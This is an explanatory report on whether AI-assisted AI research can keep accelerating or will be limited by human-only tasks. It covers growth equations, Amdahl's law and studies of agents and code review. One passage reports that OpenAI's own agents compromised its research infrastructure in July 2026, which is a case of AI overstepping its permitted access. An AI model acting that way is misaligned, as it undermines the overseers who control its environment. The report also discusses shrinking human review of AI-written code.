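# Can AI-assisted research keep accelerating, or do tasks that need humans limit it?

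## The research feedback loop and the two opposing arguments

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the research that produces new AI systems. They write code for training models, help run experiments and analyse the results. If this help makes the next system better, that system can help more with the one after it. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). Some of them expect it to end in an intelligence explosion, which is very fast and accelerating AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. Others expect people to be the bottleneck, meaning the input or step whose scarcity limits total output however plentiful the other inputs become. If some research tasks continue to need a person, better machines will not speed up those tasks.

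### One round of the loop

A laboratory might want its next language model to learn more from the same amount of computing. A researcher proposes changes to the training procedure, and an AI system writes the code, starts trial runs on small models and summarises the results. The researcher then decides which changes to include in a large training run, which produces a new model. If the new model makes fewer mistakes and can work longer without supervision, the laboratory can give it more of the work in the next round, perhaps a series of trial runs where the previous model could handle only one.

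Parts of this feedback loop are a decade old. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites work from 2016 that used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and work from 2022 that used it to design a more efficient way to multiply matrices. The loop can also run through hardware, if AI designs better chips, or through the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools. Improving that software can make the system more capable without retraining the model.

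Progress in AI comes from either more computing power or better software, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines to include everything from training data to prompting. Software progress is hard to measure, so researchers often use algorithmic efficiency as a proxy. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), reports that it rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, measured by the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model. This figure includes progress from all sources, so it doesn't show how much the feedback loop contributed.

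### Good's argument and the step he leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. But he also wrote, in a remark included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, that the machine has the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while "man has the advantage in imagination". If this division of labour lasts, it would partly support the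 argument that humans will be a bottleneck.

The argument's weak point is the word "unquestionably". If each machine designs a better one, the machines keep improving, but the gains could shrink until progress levels off. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructs the argument step by step and adds the missing premise that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis.

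If the thesis holds and every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, fifty generations multiply intelligence by more than 100. Chalmers describes a contrary case, in which a gain of 10 percent leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations follow. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

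Chalmers does not regard this as fatal, because the thesis need not hold for every possible system or forever. If it holds for a hundred generations, and a hundred such gains are enough for superintelligence, the argument still works. That is a fair reply, but the weaker claim still needs evidence, and the philosopher David Thorstad finds very little. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* criticises Chalmers for supporting the thesis only briefly. It adds that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because it concerns how intelligence responds to hardware, whereas the thesis is about how the ability to design AI responds to intelligence. It also assumes a scale on which one machine could be 33 million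 times as intelligent as another, and nobody has agreed on such a scale.

### Four claims that the word RSI runs together

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a research note for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and still others for improvement that needs no people at all. The two economists therefore gave up on it as a technical term. This report uses the broad sense because it is the most useful for asking how much people still matter. In this sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems, which implies neither full automation nor acceleration.

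In place of the one term, Cunningham and colleagues define four.

| Term | Definition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system puts out today becomes an input to it tomorrow | Whether each round adds more than the round before |
| R&D automatability | AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers | Whether laboratories hand the work over; slow adoption or regulation could keep people in the job |
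| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to accelerate AI progress, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute | How long the acceleration lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | At what point reality departs from the equation |

Most technologies have feedback loops, and AI has had them for a long time, so the existence of one is weak evidence that AI research will keep accelerating. Good concluded that if AI research can be automated, an intelligence explosion will follow. Cunningham and colleagues object that it may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input limits the loop. In their basic model, progress can also accelerate without full automation, with a constant number of human researchers, if better AI adds enough to the research.

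The last row of the table is stricter than common usage. Forethought defines an intelligence explosion as a period of very rapid and accelerating progress that results in significantly superhuman AI, a definition that doesn't require infinite growth. This report uses that looser definition from here on unless noted otherwise. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. In some models, growth reaches infinity at a finite date, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that researchers who work with such models typically expect them to stop matching reality before then. Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date, so explosive growth need not be infinite even in theory.

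### The standard equation for research progress

Economists met the problem of self-feeding research long before AI laboratories did. In the growth models of the early 1990s, research produced ideas, ideas raised productivity, and a larger research effort meant permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this prediction, and proposed a modified model. Its central equation, applied to AI, reads:

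dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. R is the combined research input from people, AI systems and experimental computing. The constant δ (delta) sets how much progress each unit of that input yields.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the research input doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5. λ falls below 1 when researchers working at the same time chase the same ideas and have to coordinate, which the literature calls stepping on toes. This is one reason a thousand copies of an AI researcher may not achieve a thousand times as much as one.

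The exponent β (beta) covers the other drag, that ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If β were zero, a fixed research effort would keep algorithmic efficiency growing at the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, each doubling makes the next one harder, so research effort must grow to keep that percentage steady. Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2010, or about twenty times, which is roughly a millionfold increase. Jones (2021) reports in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that by the end of the period a doubling took 18 times the research effort it took in the early 1970s. If λ is 1, then 1,000,000^β = 18, so β is about 0.2, the value Jones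 gives.

With β at 0.2, doubling the number of transistors slows the growth rate by only about 13 percent if research effort stays the same. For the United States economy as a whole, Jones puts β at roughly 3, again with λ at 1, so the growth rate falls to an eighth with each doubling of A. There is no reason to assume that AI research resembles either case, and the equation doesn't determine its β.

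In the original model, the research input R is human effort, which in the long run grows no faster than the population. With AI, part of R also depends on A, because better algorithms make AI researchers cheaper to run or better at the work. A rise in A therefore raises the pace through R, while β lowers it.

Economists compare the push with the pull using elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. If 1 percent more research input raises the pace of algorithmic improvement by half a percent, the elasticity is 0.5. This elasticity is λ in the equation above.

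In the research feedback loop, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps people and machines improve the algorithms faster. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities of these links and add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. If the total exceeds one, acceleration sustains itself (see "Whether a constant speedup compounds"). Because the elasticities are multiplied, a small one at any link weakens the whole loop. Links can also weaken over time. As AI capability becomes plentiful, something that AI cannot supply may become scarce, and each further gain in capability would then do less for research.

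### The two arguments, premise by premise

The case for acceleration has three premises once the step missing from Good's argument is added. The brackets give the title of the later section that tests each premise.

1. AI systems can do tasks that belong to AI research. (How strong the feedback is in AI laboratories)
2. More capable AI systems do those tasks better, or do more of them. (Why intelligence has no agreed unit)
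3. The resulting gains in research are large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and nothing else holds the loop up. (Whether a constant speedup compounds; Limits that remain when no task needs a human; Research that depends on the physical world)

Therefore AI progress keeps accelerating, with no growth in outside inputs.

The case for a human bottleneck also has three, if one spells out an assumption that usually goes unspoken.

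4. Some steps in AI research need a human. (What makes a research task require a human)
5. Research as a whole moves at the pace of those steps. (How human-only tasks cap the speedup)
6. Improvements in AI do not remove those steps, or do not remove them fast enough. (Whether the human share can shrink fast enough)

Therefore the acceleration ends.

The section "What forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume" compares published forecasts with all six.

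Hardly anyone disputes that AI can do some research tasks, but the feedback argument depends on how large the gains are, and Good simply asserted that they would be large enough. The bottleneck argument also relies on an unsupported assumption. People limit the pace of research now because they must choose the experiments, but that doesn't show they will still limit it after three more generations of AI, when AI may choose experiments well too. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this assumption by making their claim conditional. They write that a shortage of human labour could hold back algorithmic progress if AI agents can help with only some parts of the research. Their example of a missing part is "taste", roughly the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. More computing power for AI agents would then bring smaller and smaller gains, because the supply of human judgement would not have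 grown with it.

Advocates on the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because they start from different assumptions. Forethought begins its analysis with AI systems that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, so no human-only tasks remain, and asks whether feedback outweighs diminishing returns. It thinks that feedback probably does. Even if Forethought is right, that doesn't answer someone who doubts that AI will take over every task. Similarly, an argument that people are indispensable today doesn't establish what happens once they are not.

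Both conclusions could also be true, one after the other. Progress might accelerate while AI takes over the tasks that suit it, then slow when the remaining tasks become the main constraint. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think AI's uneven abilities are likely to cause some. A spurt could still be very large. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill consider several reasons why an acceleration might not last, find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

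## What makes a research task require a human

The bottleneck argument begins with the claim that some steps in AI research need a human. A step is a human-only task if AI does not yet have the ability to do it, if AI lacks information that people have, or if people have decided not to let AI do it. Only the lack of ability is certain to shrink as AI gets better at research.

### Ability, information and decisions

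The usual examples of research tasks that AI cannot yet do well are choosing which problem to work on and judging which of fifty results matters. As AI gets better at research, it will by definition be able to do more of these tasks, so fewer will remain. How quickly that happens is less certain, because AI might improve enormously at programming while still choosing problems poorly.

Some tasks require a human because the AI lacks information, such as what a client wants from a product or which risks a laboratory's leaders would accept. A more capable AI does not automatically know these things. It can guess better and ask better questions, but someone still has to answer them, and people often don't know the answer in advance. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives the example of asking an AI to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. When the AI proposes an app that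 is legally doubtful or would collapse after six months, the person discovers a preference they had never stated.

Researchers no longer need to ask a person for some information once an AI can find it. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that attendance fell during 2026 as AI took over the troubleshooting, and that one team has stopped holding the sessions. Much of what the people running these sessions knew was presumably already in the code and error logs.

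Some tasks also require a human because people have decided to keep them, such as approving a large training run, reviewing its safety or taking responsibility for a release. An AI might be able to do these well without being allowed to. Better AI can give people reasons to tighten the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, had compromised its research infrastructure, and it restricted the computing environment it uses for training. In August, early evidence that its new model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led to further restrictions. In the following week, the computing that OpenAI allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 percent. A company can also stop requiring human approval overnight, without any improvement in AI.

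Some research steps take the same time whoever does them. A three-week training run takes three weeks whether a person or an AI started it, so the wait does not make it a human-only task. To check whether a person is slowing a step down, one can imagine replacing them with an AI that has the same ability, information and authority. If the step would go no faster, the person was not causing the delay. Waiting for computers, clinical trials or laboratory work would therefore delay an AI researcher as well (see "Research that depends on the physical world"). Someone who counts such waiting as human work will overestimate how much automating the humans would speed up research.

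### Liang's novelty bottleneck

Liang's model, from March 2026, is an attempt to work out how much human effort remains when agents do most of a job. It treats a task as a set of E separate decisions. For a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) of these, the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants, and Liang calls these decisions novel. The person has to specify the novel decisions, check the agent's output, correct its errors and split the task into pieces that the agent can handle. Liang assumes that each of these four costs grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so total human effort H is:

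H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

The constants c_v, c_c and c_d are the costs per decision of checking (or verification), correction and decomposition.

In one of Liang's simulations, 30 percent of the decisions are novel. Specifying a novel decision takes one unit of human effort, checking any decision takes 0.05 units, and correcting an error takes two. The agent gets 95 percent of routine decisions right but only 30 percent of novel ones. A task of 1,000 decisions then takes 300 units to specify, 50 to check and 490 to correct, or 840 in total. A better agent gets 99 percent of routine decisions and 70 percent of novel ones right, catches 80 percent of its own errors and needs less checking. The total then falls to about 360 units, 300 of them for specification.

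Doubling the task to 2,000 decisions doubles the human effort with either agent. The better agent lowers the coefficient on E from 0.84 to 0.36 but leaves the exponent at 1. Liang fitted exponents between 0.999 and 1.004 in all his main simulations. He had assumed that every cost is proportional to the size of the task, so these fits are not evidence about real work. He acknowledges this and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping".

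The exponent also matters less for acceleration than the coefficient does. The exponent describes what happens as the task gets larger, whereas the dispute over recursive self-improvement is about what happens as the AI gets better. When the coefficient falls from 0.84 to 0.36, the same researchers can direct 2.3 times as much work. If it kept halving, the amount of work they could direct would keep doubling, even with the exponent fixed at 1. A lasting bottleneck therefore requires the coefficient to stop falling. In the simulation it cannot go below 0.3, because ν stays at 0.3 however good the agent becomes.

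Liang's discussion of reliability has the same weakness. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes 100 steps without error only 36.6 percent of the time, so a person has to check in at intervals. If each stretch between checks must have at least an 80 percent chance of being error-free, the person must check every 4 steps at 95 percent reliability per step, every 22 steps at 99 percent, and every 223 steps at 99.9 percent. A task of 1,000 steps then needs about 250, 45 and 4 checks, respectively. Liang stresses that the number of checks is still proportional to the length of the task, and that each extra "nine" of reliability takes about as much engineering effort as the one before. But each extra nine also removes about nine tenths of the checks, which is a large gain for the same effort.

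### Whether the novel share stays fixed

The model holds ν constant during a task, and Liang names learning on the job as the most likely way for it to fail. Suppose an agent learned so much from each answer that the chance of a decision being novel was 1 for the first, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. A task of 1,000 decisions would contain about 7 novel ones instead of 300, and a task of 2,000 would contain about 8. Larger tasks would then take hardly more effort to specify, but the effort of checking them would still grow in proportion to their size unless the person came to trust the agent. Liang wrote that no current system learns this way.

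ν falls from one task to the next even without such a breakthrough. Liang concedes this, since new models know more and work that was once novel becomes routine. He expects a smooth decline over decades, as with writing, calculus and programming, but does not rule out a sudden drop. The historical comparison does not support his view very well, because people had to learn calculus one at a time, whereas a laboratory can give a new model to all its researchers on the same day.

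ν also combines two reasons an agent may fail to make the right decision. Nobody may have told it what the person wants, or the problem may be hard and the person may not know the answer either. Liang puts ν close to 1 for inventing a new AI architecture, but the goal there is fairly easy to state, since people want a model that performs better with the same amount of computing. They don't know how to build one, and that is a lack of ability, which better AI can remove. Liang says that human effort need not grow with the task at all when the goal is fully specified and a machine can score the result, as in tuning training settings. His model's implications for AI research therefore depend on how much of that research laboratories can turn into goals that a machine can score.

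### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on research that a machine cannot easily score (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not have memorised the findings or looked them up. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for.

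Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistics, such as providing credentials and fixing a bug in the software that ran the agents. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the authors gave the papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

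The agents ran into trouble when their first hypotheses did poorly in small tests, not because they lacked initial ideas. The authors judged those hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The agent working on tabular data rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent much of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

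Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Bias might explain a borderline rejection, but it is unlikely to explain papers this poor. The team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own agent software, and most of the same failures recurred, although this agent used up its budget in just over two days. It is less clear how much the result matters for AI progress, because Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended research and how much is raising a well-defined score. Agents have already beaten human experts at raising such scores in several tests, so if that work accounts for most progress, the agents' poor judgement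 would limit only a small part of it.

These failures came from a lack of ability, so they should become rarer as models improve. The experiment provides slight evidence of this. In trial runs with the model's extended reasoning switched off, the papers were so bad that the team did not send them to the authors.

OpenAI reports a similar division of labour in its own laboratory. On September 6, 2026, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on and which ideas and results deserve more effort, and they decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The definition therefore leaves out most of what the agents in the NeurIPS experiment did badly.

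Even within these limits the intern needs supervision. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose over those six months, so the figure may overstate how much help the newest agents need. It also counts corrections of the agent's mistakes together with clarifications, such as which dataset the researcher meant. Only the corrections, which make up for a lack of ability, should become unnecessary as models get more capable.

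OpenAI also classified its agents' output text by type of research work and found that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for the project takes thousands of lines.

### When code outruns its reviewers

In another of Liang's simulations, when an agent correctly infers 99 percent of what the person wants, each decision takes 0.06 units of human effort, 0.05 of which is checking. Once agents need little instruction, most of the remaining human work is reviewing what they produce. This shift has already partly happened at software companies.

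*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The company reached the goal after ten months. Compared with early 2025, the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

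The company responded to the extra code mostly by doing less human review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share in which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated AI reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Some of the extra code did wait for reviewers, and AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than others from the first human review to merging. More of it would have waited if human review had been a fixed requirement.

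Review at this company was therefore human-only largely by choice, and the company relaxed that rule when it became expensive, without proof that AI reviewers were as good as people. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses defects that take a long time to surface and code that becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

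Projects that publish AI research software have moved in the same direction, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with public code. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat the code. Even so, there was generally less human review where there was more evidence of automation.

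Much of the gain from faster coding also disappears before a product is finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from one year earlier, when the tools were less widespread. The table gives the paper's estimates for a developer who has adopted every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

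| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that people still have to review the changes and launch the software. They fit a model of production to these numbers and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. Below 1, the scarce input ends up limiting output (the arithmetic is in "How human-only tasks cap the speedup"). They also found more new apps in most of the large app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use of new apps in their first three months.

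The table is consistent with a human bottleneck but doesn't prove one, because Demirer and colleagues infer the scarcity of human effort from the pattern of outputs, which could have other causes. Some of the seventeenfold increase in lines of code may be padding, each release may include more improvements than before, and consumers may need time to find new apps. AI research also differs from app development because a laboratory that finds a better training method can use it without waiting for customers.

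### Mathematics, where a machine can check the work

The claim that people must stay involved is hardest to defend in mathematics, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. On Liang's account, this should nearly eliminate the effort of checking, and he accepts that AI might explore such fields and verify what it finds without human input.

Progress in 2026 was fast enough to cast doubt on any fixed ν. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August, the company presented ten results on long-standing open problems. According to a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used the same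 model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean versions. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of an existing OpenAI model.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Humans may not have chosen all the problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of them itself, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

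Only about 42 percent of the main results came with a proof checked in Lean, according to Infobae. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one affected the other two, and revised 14 more. Those 17 are a small share of the 722 manuscripts, but they reflect only the errors that someone had already found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

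Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the code expresses the theorem in the paper, because Lean verifies only that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code. OpenAI's model needed about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution. Four weeks after OpenAI released it, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. Comparing a paper with its code is a matter of ability, so AI may learn to do it reliably, but until then human reading is the slowest part of the process.

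Many mathematicians want to understand a result as well as know that it is true. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Better writing by AI would help, but no machine can understand a result on a person's behalf. OpenAI has kept private a 1,147-page proof of a still more ambitious claim, about Yang–Mills theory in physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee says it wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

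How much these readers slow research down depends on what has to wait for them. Acceptance by other mathematicians and the release of the Yang–Mills proof both have to wait, but AI can go on to write the next proof, since a model can build on a verified theorem that nobody has read. A laboratory could likewise adopt a training method because it scores better, long before any researcher understands why, unless it requires someone to understand the method first.

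## How human-only tasks cap the speedup

When AI speeds up most of a project, the remaining work takes up a growing share of the time. A small amount of human work can therefore limit the speedup of the whole project, however fast the AI becomes. The arithmetic comes from the mainframe designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel.

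### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes one year. AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The unchanged part still takes 1 − p years, and the accelerated part now takes p/s years. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the speedup of the whole project:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 95 percent of the work ten times faster, the one-year project takes 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 years, a speedup of about 6.9. If AI makes that work a hundred times faster, the speedup is about 16.8. Even if that work took no time, the other 5 percent would still take 0.05 years, so the speedup cannot exceed 20. The human share is the fraction of research work, weighted by the time people need for it, that consists of human-only tasks. The maximum speedup is 1 divided by the human share.

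Better AI adds little once a project nears its maximum speedup. Speeding up the AI's share of the work 100 times instead of 10 makes the project 2.4 times as fast, but all further AI improvement adds at most 19 percent in total. Halving the human share from 5 to 2.5 percent would raise the limit from 20 to 40 times the original speed.

The human tasks also take up a larger share of the project's time as AI speeds up the rest. They take 5 percent of the time at first, 34 percent once AI does the other work ten times faster, and 84 percent at a hundred times faster. A researcher who estimates the speedup from the tasks that used to fill the day will overestimate it, because those tasks no longer take up most of the time.

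All this holds only if the project needs the same amount of each kind of work as before. Several objections to using Amdahl's law for AI research are arguments that this condition doesn't hold.

### Newman's objection to AI 2027

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman applied the law to AI 2027, a widely read forecast from April 2025. The forecasters estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI tools or more computing power. They shortened those times to reflect the speedup they expected from AI. The table gives their median estimates as Newman reports them, and adds the largest human share that Amdahl's law allows at each speedup.

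| Milestone | Speedup of AI research | Unaided time to the next milestone | Largest human share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does any coding task the company's best engineer does, faster and more cheaply | 5 times | 3.4 years | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the job of the best human researcher, faster and in many copies | 25 times | 19 years | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 times | 95 years | 0.4% |
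| Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | – | 0.05% |

A human share of 0.05 percent is one hour in a 2,000-hour working year. Newman thinks speedups this large would require AI to accelerate practically every detail of the research. Besides designing, running and analysing experiments, laboratories have to collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. He expects this list to grow as models take on more kinds of work, and some tasks will be harder to automate than others.

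In the discussion below the essay, he gives an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1 percent of the work. AI becomes vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at 40, but gives little or no help with the other 10. Those 10 make up at least 1 percent of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

The arithmetic is right, but the 1 percent is invented. The limit depends on the total time the slow activities take, not on how long the list of activities is. If the ten took a tenth of a percent between them, research could go 1,000 times faster. Newman wrote that he knew of no serious attempt to list the activities, let alone measure them. His argument is a good reason to doubt an unsupported claim of a 2,000-fold speedup, but it doesn't establish a lower number.

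### Ways around the slow steps

AI 2027 anticipated the objection that human-only tasks cap the speedup. It considers a hypothetical AI that is very good at choosing experiments but worse than people at carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to twofold. But if researchers learn three times as much from each experiment because the AI chose it well, they need only a third as many experiments for the same progress, and the limit rises to sixfold.

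Amdahl's law takes the amount of work as given, so it leaves out the possibility that better choices would reduce the number of experiments needed. Newman replies that good choices cannot make up for every slow activity, and that AI will probably learn to choose experiments well long after it learns to carry them out. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents managed the engineering but not the choice of ideas, which supports his second point. Better choices also don't reduce the work that a laboratory does once per model, such as a final safety evaluation.

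A second reply is that people may be especially slow at some part of research that AI could do far better. One commenter imagined 200 activities running in parallel, of which 199 take people a year each and one takes them 100 years. An AI that is half as fast as people at some of the 199 but 100 times faster at the slow one would finish in two years instead of 100. This is correct, but Amdahl's law predicts it too, because the slow activity in the example is not a human-only task. Newman objected that no single activity dominates AI research in this way.

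A weaker form of the reply is more plausible. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If the same holds in AI research, the first tasks automated will free more time than you would expect from their number. The paradox also implies that the remaining tasks will be the ones machines are worst at.

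The third reply is that people change what they do when some of their work becomes much faster. Researchers stop reading the literature when another hour of reading is less useful than an hour spent on something else. If reading takes almost no time with AI, they will want a much more thorough review. They can also replace slow work with fast work, for instance by trying twenty versions of a method instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Some of the slow work may turn out to be unnecessary, as the software company in the study by He and colleagues decided about much of its human code review.

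This reply is right for most research, so Amdahl's limit is usually too low. The reply fails for steps that people have reserved for themselves, because extra code can't replace a required signature. For other steps, the size of the correction depends on how well work that AI speeds up can replace work that it doesn't, which economists can express as a number.

The last reply was the strongest objection to Newman's argument. A commenter pointed out that a superhuman AI researcher can, by definition, do everything the best human researchers do, including the slowest step. No human-only tasks remain at that milestone, so Amdahl's law sets no limit on later speedups. If AI matched people at Newman's ten slow activities but worked 30 times faster, the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000.

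Newman accepted that his use of Amdahl's law had mostly rested on a misunderstanding of the milestones, but he still disagreed about the dates. He thinks that if a superhuman AI researcher has to cover every activity, people without AI help would need longer than the forecasters' range of 1.5 to 10 years to go from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher.

Including AI's weakest skill in the definition of a milestone removes the limit after that milestone, but delays the milestone until AI has that skill. It also doesn't help with the superhuman coder, in the first row of the table, which only has to be good at coding and so leaves human-only tasks in place. Under Amdahl's law, a fivefold speedup would then require coding to take up at least 80 percent of the work. If coding took up half, the speedup could be at most twofold, and the forecasters would need abundant code to make up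 for much of the other work to reach five. The same commenter conceded that Newman's objection applies to the superhuman coder but doubted that it would change the outcome much.

### Tasks that partly replace one another

How far cheap work can make up for expensive work depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one kind of work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, researchers use σ percent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0 they need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, which is the case Amdahl's law describes.

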